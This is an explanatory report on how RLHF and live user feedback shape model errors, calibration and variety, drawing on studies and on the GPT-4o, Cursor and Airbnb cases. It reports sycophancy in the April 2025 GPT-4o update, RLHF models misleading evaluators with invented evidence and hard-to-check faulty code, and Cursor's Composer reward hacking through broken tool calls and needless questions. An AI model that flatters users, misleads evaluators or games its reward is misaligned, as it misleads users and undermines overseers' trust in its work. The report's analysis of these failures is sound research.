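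| Who scores the answer | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Average for a guess with a 10% chance | Guessing pays when the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exam | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0% |
| Exam with a penalty | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2.60 | 75% |
| Rater who checks the facts | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 50% |
| Rater who can rarely spot an error | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.91 | always |

Human feedback can therefore discourage guessing more than an ordinary exam does, or encourage it more, depending on how well raters detect errors. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that the reward model learns this preference. But developers can instruct raters to reward humility, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduce some kinds of falsehood, including conspiracy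 theories and common misconceptions.

The incentive to guess does not depend on human feedback. A verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise also encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. Most of the benchmarks developers use to compare models do the same. Kalai and colleagues show that the incentive exists, but their argument doesn't measure how much of any particular model's guessing it explains.

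A model's guesses often vary from run to run. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts, though the birthday is in autumn. Such variation is useful because it warns users that the answers are unreliable.

Other errors are harder to detect. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, so a majority vote would still have been wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) similarly notes that a model can give a wrong answer by repeating a familiar human misconception, not only by guessing at random.

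### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure variety with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each step of an answer. (Strictly, it counts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The definition is

B = exp(H / N)

where N is the length of the answer and H is the entropy of the model's distribution over whole answers. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is. If a model chose between two equally likely words at every step, B would be 2. A value of 1.2 is about what results when one word has a 95% chance and a single alternative has 5%.

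The team estimated B from 50 sampled answers per prompt, using base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. The tasks included exam questions, news articles, stories, and writing under constraints such as a list of banned words. Another task used a string of random characters as the prompt.

Tuning reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. At the start of an answer, it could fall much further, from about 12 to 1.2. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have the equivalent of about 250,000 equally likely openings, and the tuned model would have two or three. Tuning also changed the branching factor more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

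Variety falls as an answer gets longer even in base models, because each word narrows what can follow. To separate this from the effect of tuning, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens. The branching factor jumped in both base and tuned models, then fell again as they continued writing. In a one-step agent test, the branching factor also rose when models were told that part of a plan had failed, but it rose less in heavily tuned models. An agent whose next step hardly varies after such news may be responding correctly or may be carrying on regardless, and we can't tell which from the branching factor.

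Another experiment tested whether tuning creates these narrow paths or only steers the model onto them. The base version of Llama 3 70B wrote most of each answer, but whenever its most likely next word had a low probability, the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied one word instead. Most of the supplied words came early, and the base model's branching factor dropped quickly afterwards. A few words in the style of a tuned assistant, such as "Sure", may be enough to steer a base model onto a predictable path it had already learned. This fits the reweighting formula, which never adds new answers.

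Much of the narrowing happens before any preference training. Yang and colleagues measured it on a story-writing task, using models whose developers had released versions from intermediate training stages.

| Model | Fall from supervised fine-tuning | Further fall from preference training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |
| RLHFlow and OpenRLHF models | 42% (4.05 to 2.35) | 8% (2.35 to about 2.17) |

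Preference training for the OLMo models used DPO. In the third case, DPO and PPO gave almost the same result. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new preferences on the model's latest outputs preserved some of the variety. The headline 2- to 5-fold fall therefore overstates the effect of human feedback, whose share of the fall depends on the model and the training recipe.

### Less variation at the same accuracy

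Yang and colleagues also tested accuracy on science and mathematics exam questions, running each model at a common randomness setting and at a much higher one. At the common setting, they also measured how much the result varied when they resampled the answers.

| Model | Accuracy, common setting | Accuracy, high randomness | Standard deviation, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 27.8 |
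| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 31.5 |

The 70B pair is the most informative because its two versions were almost equally accurate at the common setting. Tuning made the model's results much more consistent between runs. Total variance depends only on the success rate, so it was almost the same for both versions. Variance between questions therefore rose as variance between runs fell, which means the tuned model's remaining errors were more systematic. If the standard deviations describe a typical question, the share of total variance that lies between questions rose from roughly 55% to 84%.

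In the 8B pair, the tuned version did better on both counts but still lost a fifth of its accuracy at high randomness. Tuning doesn't always make a model insensitive to its settings, although Yang and colleagues describe tuned models' losses as typically below 10%.

They also call the branching factor a strong predictor of this spread, and it does rank models of the same size correctly. But two reasoning models of different sizes both had a branching factor of 1.23, with standard deviations of 27.1 and 14.3, so the measure can't replace repeated runs.

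Even when a model's word choices vary little, its answers to a task can vary a lot. At a branching factor of 1.2, an answer of 100 tokens has the equivalent of about 80 million equally likely versions. Most may differ only in phrasing, but some will differ in substance. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of language models for automating medical assessment, ran twelve models three times each. Several made no errors on the runs they completed but failed to complete at least one.

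### Which answer the model settles on

If training concentrates a model on a few outputs, it matters which ones. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, studied this by asking models for a random choice, such as a digit from 0 to 9. They followed OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning. For each of 15 tasks, they wrote 100 openings for the answer, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid answers for each.

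The base models' choices depended heavily on the opening. They chose 7 most often after one opening and 1 most often after another. After supervised fine-tuning, the model made nearly the same choices whatever the opening, and these closely matched those the base model had made after one particular opening.

DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated probability further on the seed's most common outputs. By the end, the probability on those outputs was about 1.43 times its starting value in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tülu 3. Probability did not concentrate in the same way when the task was to pick from 500 numbers.

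A seed from one family's base model also predicted the other family's choices after tuning. This suggests that models from different developers may converge on similar outputs because they learned from similar text. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because Samanta and colleagues found each seed by searching 100 candidates for the base distribution closest to the tuned one, and the best match among that many will often be fairly close. They also tested only two small models, on choices with no right answer. If factual questions behave the same way, an early stage of training could determine which mistake a model repeats, and that mistake would be hard to correct with later feedback.

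For creative work, losing variety is a drawback in itself. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that chooses word by word between a base model and its tuned version, and reports a better balance of quality and variety than either model achieves alone. For factual questions, losing variety is a problem mainly when it hides uncertainty about the answer.

### Calibration before and after training

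Pretraining pushes a model toward calibration. If the model assigns 90% probability to a set of continuations that follow only 80% of the time, lowering that probability reduces its training loss. Kalai and colleagues argue that well-trained base models should therefore have little miscalibration of this kind.

Calibration doesn't make base models truthful. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, one analysis predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always declining to answer, but its output would then no longer match the text it learned from. A model that usefully says "I don't know" can therefore be less calibrated in this technical sense.

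OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model's calibration before and after post-training. It uses expected calibration error, which groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this error rose from 0.007 in the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training, or from under 1 percentage point to about 7. On the multiple-choice parts of a wider set of exams, average scores barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%. Post-training included more than human feedback, so the comparison doesn't show which stage made calibration worse.

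Training can worsen a model's calibration without changing its accuracy. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a calibrated base model gives one of them 80% probability, so that answer is right on 80% of questions. If training raises the odds to the power 2.5, from 4 to 1 to 32 to 1, without changing which answer the model favours, the model will give that answer about 97% probability but still be right on only 80% of questions.

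| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the favourite answer | 80% | 97% |
| How often the favourite is right | 80% | 80% |
| Error rate of a single sampled answer | 32% | 22% |
| Share of variance between questions | 26% | 83% |

The error rate falls because the trained model less often gives its second most likely answer, which is usually wrong. The model has learned nothing new about the questions. Users could have judged how doubtful the most likely answer was from the split among the base model's repeated answers, but the trained model gives the same answer almost every time, including on the fifth of questions where that answer is wrong.

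This damage is partly reversible. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) found that raising an RLHF model's temperature to 2.5, which flattens its probabilities, largely restored its calibration. In the example, the same adjustment turns 97% back into 80%. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that asking RLHF models to state their confidence in words often roughly halved the calibration error compared with using their internal probabilities. The models had kept some information about their uncertainty, even though their internal probabilities no longer reflected it accurately.

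More recent work suggests that what the reward measures matters more than whether a person supplies it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani, Puri and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse. Adding a score for how well the model's stated confidence matched the result improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

### The same wrong answer for many users

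Whether errors are random or systematic matters a lot across all of a model's users, though it may not matter to a person who asks a question once. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question, and the model's error rate over all such questions is 20%. If each answer fails independently, as with Agent A in the first section, about 200 people get a wrong answer, with a standard deviation of 13. With Agent B, either all 1,000 get a wrong answer or none do, and the standard deviation is 400.

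For n users and an overall success rate m, the variance of the number of wrong answers is

n × m(1 − m) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the share of variance that lies between questions. Even when ρ is only 0.1, the standard deviation for 1,000 users is 127, ten times the figure for independent errors. Training that moves variance from runs to questions raises ρ, so it can make the number of people misled at once less predictable even as the average error falls.

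Shared errors also weaken the usual ways of checking an answer. Two colleagues who get the same reply from the same model have little more evidence than one of them had alone. Rewording the question helps less if the tuned model responds similarly to every wording, as in the random-choice experiments. Switching to another developer's model may not help either. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports that different model families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Overlapping training data or shared learned associations could explain this, but the study could not determine which.

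A repeated error is easier to reproduce than a random one, and correcting it helps every user at once. But someone first has to recognise that the answer is wrong, and the people in Zhou and colleagues' study often accepted wrong answers on the hardest tasks.

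## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: user ratings as a reward

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Part of the update's training signal came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI has explained the episode in some detail but has given no figures for how often the flattery occurred.

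Researchers call this fault sycophancy, and they define it in different ways. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment it should have corrected or qualified. The April update produced some clear cases. VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT called one user's joke business idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. ChatGPT also praised the clarity of another user, who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

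### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI tests many small training changes separately before combining them into one updated model (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The April update combined changes to how GPT-4o handled user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the clicks probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, but it does not blame them alone.

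The reweighting formula from the first section shows how changes that look harmless alone can do this together. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a candid or a flattering answer before training, and the candid answer's reward is higher by 0.30. With β at 0.05, the trained model gives the flattering answer 0.25% of the time. If three changes each reduce the candid answer's advantage by 0.12, any one of them raises that rate to 2.7%, which a tester could easily overlook. Two raise it to 23%, and all three to 77%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account does not give its reward weights.

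OpenAI's offline tests, which run a new model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, as did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some worried more about its tone and style. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy either. OpenAI released the model because the users who tried it seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

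The A/B test was a weak check on this update. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and thumbs ratings were also part of the reward in training. If people reward flattery in training, they will probably reward it in the test too.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

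OpenAI then said it would block a launch over issues such as hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and announce even subtle updates. Willison (2025), who blogs about software and language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over its testers.

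Most of these changes concern detection. OpenAI addressed training in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), where it admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

### The same fault for every user

OpenAI did not publish repeated runs of the same prompts, so we cannot tell from its account whether the update made individual answers more consistent. But the fault was the same across users. ChatGPT had one default personality for its 500 million weekly users, and the update changed it for all of them within two days.

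Sycophancy also makes errors depend on what the user believes. Suppose a model always endorses the user's view, and 30% of users hold a false belief about some question. The model's error rate across users is 30%, but those users get a wrong answer every time they ask and the other 70% never do, so no user sees any variation between runs. A tester who asks the question neutrally may not see the error.

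Average ratings can rise while this happens. Suppose approval rises by 3 points in the 98% of conversations where extra warmth does no harm, and falls by 30 points in the 2% where the user needed to hear that they were wrong. The average still rises by about 2.3 points. If the users in that 2% enjoy the agreement and rate it highly, the harm raises the average further. A larger A/B test would not help, because it would only measure the average more precisely.

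Users posted examples of the flattery within days, and a single rollback removed the update for everyone. A rarer fault might have lasted much longer.

### Approval and correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure the gap between people's approval of an answer and its correctness. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each and gave people limited time to judge outputs from before and after RLHF.

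In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program. Students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct and could run it on their own tests.

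Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare the answers of two models. They had too few human ratings for the programming task, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, an automatic check designed to imitate the simple tests the students tended to write.

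| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rate for their outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so changes in which questions the model failed do not affect it. Evaluators also spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs. In the reading task, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. In the programming task, their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators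 wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the experiment may explain much of the effect. The training code for the reading task cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers, which made it almost perfectly consistent while its accuracy stayed near chance.

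They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. With these changes, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. But they reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

The figures in the table are therefore good evidence that people can be worse judges of a model whose reward could not track the truth, but poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that user feedback has already had this effect in production. A user who clicks thumbs-up on advice about a business plan often can't check whether the advice is right, which is much the same problem that reward model had.

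### Optimising an imperfect reward for too long

In over-optimisation, the score on the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls, as in the first section's example of a slightly wrong reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of a human judge. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised language models against these smaller reward models, and scored the results with the large one.

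The large model's score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, the large model's score followed

score = d × (a − b × d)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

score = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. By the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/2b and is gone at twice that distance. By the second, it is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. The team fitted the best-of-n formula on values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict results for n up to 60,000.

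Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The drift penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve for methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality.

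These curves show averages, so a small decline in every answer could look the same as a few terrible answers. The GPT-4o incident resembles over-optimisation in that higher approval no longer meant higher quality, but OpenAI blames the mix of rewards and does not mention training for too long.

### When the reward's errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the drift penalty can fail to limit the damage from reward errors. They treat the learned reward as true usefulness plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward while staying almost identical to its starting point and becoming no more useful.

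It can do this by changing very few answers. A model could raise its average reward by about 1 or more by giving an answer with a reward above 1,000 once in every 1,000 answers, or above a million once in every million. The table shows how much KL divergence this takes. The starting model's chance of giving an answer with a reward above t is 1/t³ with the heavy tail and e^−t with the light tail.

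| Reward of the extreme answers | How often the trained model gives them | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty falls towards zero as the extreme answers become rarer, so it no longer prevents them. A model like the one in the last row would behave normally 999,999 times in a million, and neither its average user rating nor its measured drift would reveal the extreme answers.

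The result holds if true usefulness is light-tailed and the reward depends only on the finished text. It shows that such models exist, but not that training would produce one. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely move the model far from its starting point. A bounded reward prevents the failure.

They also prove a more hopeful result for light-tailed errors. If the errors are independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty enough can make the model as useful as one likes. They acknowledge that this independence does not seem to hold in practice. When they tested two open reward models, the scores were consistent with light tails, so the failure is more a risk for future rewards than a known fault in those models.

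The GPT-4o incident does not demonstrate this result. OpenAI's account does not describe how the reward's errors were distributed or whether the company used a drift penalty. The fault was also of a different kind, because it affected so many ordinary conversations that users noticed it within days. A modest preference for agreeable answers, shared by many users, would be enough to explain it.

### What later measurements found

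Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a learned reward makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. This happens when the starting model's agreeing answers tend to get higher rewards than its correcting ones, with the highest rewards counting most. The size of the change also depends on the starting model's run-to-run variance, p(1 − p), where p is its chance of agreeing.

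If training triples the odds of agreement, a model that agreed 50% of the time will agree 75% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 3%. Training therefore has little effect on what the model already gets right consistently. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty on agreement that prevents the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible.

People's preference for agreement seems weaker than the GPT-4o incident might suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in three sets of human judgements, using an AI grader that matched human labels on about 92% of test items. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

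The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew its raters from five countries. Agreement was often appropriate in these examples. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The difference therefore depends heavily on who gives the ratings and what they are asked to judge.

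AI feedback can also encourage sycophancy. The same team used an AI judge to train a small Llama model on values chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony. Instructions that stressed these values led to about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down.

Some sycophancy comes from pretraining. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open models on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source.

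When a user objected without giving a reason, base models mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained model abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did, even answers it had held firmly. As with GPT-4's calibration, this comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback.

Sycophancy can also vary between users of the same model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect.

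Approval is still a poor way to detect sycophancy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under different instructions while a user repeatedly argued for another answer. The model was 81.9% accurate when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to be strongly sycophantic.

About 400 other people then used one of these versions, or a mildly sycophantic one, to discuss policy or get feedback on their emails. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Their ratings of the ordinary and strongly sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. These tasks gave them little chance to catch a factual error, but the same is true of many conversations in which people ask a chatbot for advice.

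### The case for keeping user ratings

OpenAI still regards thumbs ratings as useful when it combines them with other signals. It points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and argues that a more comprehensive set of rewards produces better models. The argument is plausible for failures that users can see. A user whose code crashes, or whose question the model misunderstood, knows about an error that a hired rater might miss. The argument is weaker for a thumbs-up on personal advice, because the user may not learn for months, if ever, whether the advice was good.

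OpenAI's account includes no direct test of this case. The company could run one by training several versions of the same model, each with a different weight on user ratings in the reward. It could then measure separately how often each version fixes failures that users can see and how often it endorses users' false beliefs.

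## Coding and customer-support agents retrained on live user feedback

Users of a coding assistant give feedback when they keep a suggested edit, delete it, or write back to complain. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, turns this behaviour into a training reward, and Airbnb has retrained a customer-support system on notes its staff made while handling live cases. These users and staff are doing real work, so they have more reason than hired raters to care whether the output is right. But the companies mostly publish average effects, on measures that are only loosely related to errors.

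### Cursor Tab: when to show nothing

Cursor's completion model, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever somebody types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so Cursor wants Tab to show nothing when nobody could guess the next edit from the code so far.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

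0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of -0.15. A model that maximises this reward therefore shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The reward works like the exam described earlier, with the penalty for a wrong answer set at a third of the marks for a right one. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to other places in the code and suggest more.

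GitHub's Copilot had used a separate filter for this problem in 2022. The filter scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language, and hid those that scored below 15%. Cursor trained the decision into Tab itself with a policy gradient method. Tab chooses its suggestions partly at random, programmers accept or reject them, and each update makes the rewarded choices more likely and the penalised ones less likely. In symbols, the gradient of the average reward is the average of

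R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R is the reward. The average has to run over actions from the version of the model that Cursor is updating. After every update, Cursor therefore needs to put the new version in front of users and collect fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per round in 2025.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its accept rate was 28% higher. The 28% is probably a relative change, in which case programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Jain does not give the accept rate itself. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* (2025), a commentary on the project, gives a guess of about 30% for the old model, which the table uses.

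| | Shown | Accepted | Rejected | Accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| New model, as reported | 790 | 303 | 487 | 38% |
| Old model, hiding 210 suggestions that nobody would accept | 790 | 300 | 490 | 38% |
| Old model, hiding 210 suggestions with a 10% chance each | 790 | 279 | 511 | 35% |

Withholding alone could raise the accept rate by 27%, nearly the whole gain, but only if Tab withheld no suggestions that a programmer would have accepted. That is unlikely with a threshold like 25%. In the last row, withholding raises the accept rate by 18%, and the new model would have needed about 24 more accepted suggestions from better predictions. We can't tell from Jain's two figures which row is closer to the truth. ZenML makes the same point about selection, and adds that the previous model may have differed in other ways.

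Either way, programmers had to dismiss far fewer bad suggestions. The suggestions they see are also more uniform, because Tab no longer shows the least promising ones. But a programmer who works in a language that Tab predicts badly may now see very few suggestions. The accept rate counts only the suggestions Tab shows, so this loss would not lower it.

### Composer: a new version every five hours

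Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs terminal commands and edits code over many steps. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding environments. Cursor can simulate a computer quite faithfully but has more trouble simulating the person who directs the work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes an additional training stage in which Composer learns from real users.

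Cursor records how users respond to the current version of Composer, collecting billions of tokens from these interactions. It turns this data into rewards and uses them to calculate how to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs the updated model on tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the updated model to users. The cycle takes about five hours.

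The speed helps keep the training data close to what the current model does. Jackson and colleagues say that even then, the live reward is noisy and needs large batches. Older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor has not published the reward. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, declined to discuss the reward for its main training run. He said only that in the live stage, Cursor looks for signals that a user was "happy or sad" about an output. He also explained that live feedback can't build an agent from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so it would get no feedback.

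Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model for the user.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues do not say whether these changes are relative or in percentage points. The change in latency can only be relative, so the other two probably are as well. For example, if 10% of users had been sending dissatisfied follow-ups, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring that to 9.7%, while a fall of 3.13 percentage points would bring it to 6.9%.

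The post also gives no baseline rates, sample sizes or confidence intervals, and it doesn't describe the control group. Chance may not be the main worry, though. If the baseline were 10%, about 70,000 independent interactions per group would be enough to distinguish a 3.13% relative fall from zero at the 95% confidence level, and Cursor probably has many more.

It is harder to know how well the measures track errors. An edit can persist because it is right or because nobody has noticed the bug yet. A user who gives up and writes the code by hand sends no follow-up. Composer also became faster, which could have made some users more forgiving. The reward comes from users' responses, so it may overlap with the measures in the test, as thumbs ratings did in OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update. The results suggest that users respond slightly better to Composer on average, and that an unknown part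 of this improvement comes from a lower error rate.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Cursor found two forms of reward hacking in its live training. The first involved tool calls, such as requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not bring a negative reward.

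Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a valid attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a broken tool call is discarded and scores 0. A broken call therefore scores better on average whenever the chance of success is below 50%. The same arithmetic applies to Tab. Cursor wanted Tab to make no suggestion when it was likely to be wrong, but a broken tool call leaves the user's task undone. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

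In the second, less obvious form, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it carried no penalty for code Composer didn't write. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking them. Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had left the reward alone. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, though they don't describe the new version.

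This kind of avoidance can make an agent look more accurate and more consistent. Suppose users make 500 easy requests, where 95% of edits persist, and 500 hard ones, where 50% do.

| | Edits made | Edits that persist | Share that persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer edits every time | 1,000 | 725 | 72.5% |
| Composer edits only on easy requests | 500 | 475 | 95% |

In the second row, the agent completes a third less work, but its edits succeed more often and their success rate no longer differs between easy and hard requests. If only edits are counted, training appears to have cut both the error rate and the between-task variance. To rule out such a hidden drop in completed work, a company has to publish both the share of requests that lead to an edit and the share of edits that persist. Cursor charts Composer's editing rate over time but leaves it out of its table of A/B results.

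Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users who need something done will object, so each attempt works as a bug report. This is convincing for both of Cursor's examples, since a user can see at once that the agent has not done the work, but less so for a security flaw that nobody finds for a year.

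Simulated training can also lead to reward hacking. Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. The company warned that this had made the model more prone to reward hacking, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026).

### Airbnb's support pilot

Airbnb's system drafts replies for its support staff, who decide what to send. When a customer writes in, one model searches a knowledge base of about 10,000 documents, another ranks the results, and a language model writes a reply using the best of them. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which 40 staff members annotated the system's output while they served customers in the United States. Each covered about 11 cases a day, for a total of more than 5,000.

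For each case, the staff member saw two drafts and supplied four kinds of annotation:

- which draft was better, and by how much
- whether they would use it, and why
- whether the documents behind it were relevant
- which documents or facts the system had missed

The last two trained the search and ranking models. Staff members' preferences between drafts and their decisions about whether to use them trained the writing model through ORPO, a method that, much like DPO, learns from pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Human reviewers and a language model compared the annotations with what the staff member had sent and flagged inconsistencies, such as preferring one draft but using the other. Another filter, also based on a language model, removed about a third of the writing model's training examples. Updates took weeks instead of three months.

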